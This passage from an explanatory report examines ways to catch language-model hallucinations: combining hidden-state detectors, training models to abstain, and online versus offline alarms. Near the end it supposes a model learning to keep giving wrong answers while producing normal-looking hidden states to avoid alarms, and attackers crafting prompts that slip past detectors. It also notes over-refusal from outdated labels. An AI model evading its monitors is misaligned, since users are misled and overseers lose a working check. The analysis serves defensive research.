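| Effects of attention heads | 0.908 | 0.666 | 0.805 |
| Both, joined in one vector | 0.468 | 0.997 | 0.850 |
| Both, with their scores averaged | 0.909 | 0.851 | 0.843 |

Each measurement did well where the other did poorly, but on average neither way of combining them beat hidden states alone. On sentence pairs, joining the vectors gave worse detection than either measurement alone. Combining perplexity and distance helped with Ren and colleagues' summarizer, so the benefit of a second signal depends on both how different the two signals are and how a system combines them.

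A separate network may have different blind spots, but it lacks information about the generating model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model rather than an external decoder to interpret its hidden states. This persona has direct access to those states, and the paper cites studies in which models explained their own computations better than other models could. Such access may reveal more of the information the model holds, but it can't reveal a distinction the model never represented.

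### Training the model to abstain

A developer could avoid the separate detector by training the language model itself to abstain when it is too likely to be wrong. If the reward uses the points from the earlier example, abstaining maximizes the model's expected reward whenever its probability of being right is below c/(1 + c).

Training the model to abstain has two advantages over a separate detector. The model can use everything in its hidden states, including whether it can recall a fact, while a separate detector measures only whether the question is unusual. The model can also give a more useful response than silence, such as "I know of no such species" or "Which Cambridge do you mean?"

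The unknown-name features in Gemma suggest that models already have some of the information they need to abstain. Abstention training could teach them to use it when answering, a remedy that the split-brain comparison would support. Frontier systems also rarely claim to know about invented bacteria, which is encouraging, although that result does not isolate the effect of abstention training.

The regress objection applies here too. The reward changes the model's behaviour only on the training questions and on others that the model represents similarly. Suppose a model is always wrong about invented citations, and c is 3. Every answer loses three points, so training on such questions strongly favours abstention. But if the training data contain invented people and no invented citations, the loss does not determine whether the model also learns to abstain on citations.

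Good labels are also hard to maintain. Like the labels for P(IK), they are specific to one model, and further training may change which questions that model can answer. Training on the old labels can then make it refuse questions it could answer or guess at ones it no longer can. Excessive refusal is a real problem, as the HalluLens results showed.

Supporters of a separate detector can argue that abstention training uses the same network to produce an answer and evaluate it. A detector with its own representation could catch some errors that this network cannot.

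A detector can be combined with abstention training, but the usual test overstates how much the detector adds to a model that already abstains. Suppose that after abstention training, a model invents answers to only 50 of 1,000 questions about non-existent things. A detector that flags 90% of the 1,000 questions seems useful, but the 100 it misses could include all 50 of the invented answers. A better test would count how many of those 50 the detector flags and how many good answers to real questions it blocks.

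### How much authority an alarm should have

Stopping a bad answer requires a detector that works the first time a new kind of failure appears. Johnston and colleagues call this the online setting. In the offline setting, a developer can collect many new examples before looking for anomalies, which helps most when the same failure recurs. With Mistral, the best average AUROC was 0.852 online and 0.936 offline, so the higher score applies only to reviewing past answers.

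A detector that can block answers also becomes a target for attackers. EleutherAI tested similar detectors on images altered to fool a classifier. Mahalanobis distance detected the altered images with an AUROC of about 0.8 when the classifier was an ordinary one, but did no better than chance when the classifier had been made more resistant to such attacks. An attacker who knew how the detector worked could also look for a prompt that changed the answer without being flagged, but EleutherAI did not test attacks aimed at the detectors themselves.

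A developer might also train the language model to avoid alarms, since each one interrupts a user. The model could learn to abstain on questions it cannot answer, or it could keep giving wrong answers while producing hidden states that look normal. Both behaviors would earn the same reward unless the developer also checked the answers. A detector that shares no hidden states with the model would be harder to evade in the second way, because changing the model's hidden states would not change the detector's score for the question.

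Less drastic responses reduce the harm from false alarms but do not always help. When Saeed and colleagues applied a stricter confidence threshold to inputs that looked unfamiliar, the error rate barely changed. A stricter threshold cannot reliably filter out errors if the confidence score does not separate right answers from wrong ones on those inputs. Redirecting a question to a search tool avoids this problem by bringing in new information. Johnston and colleagues suggest that an anomaly signal could trigger deeper investigation. A detector used this way can be less accurate than one that blocks answers, because a false alarm adds only the time of one check and the user can still receive a correct answer.
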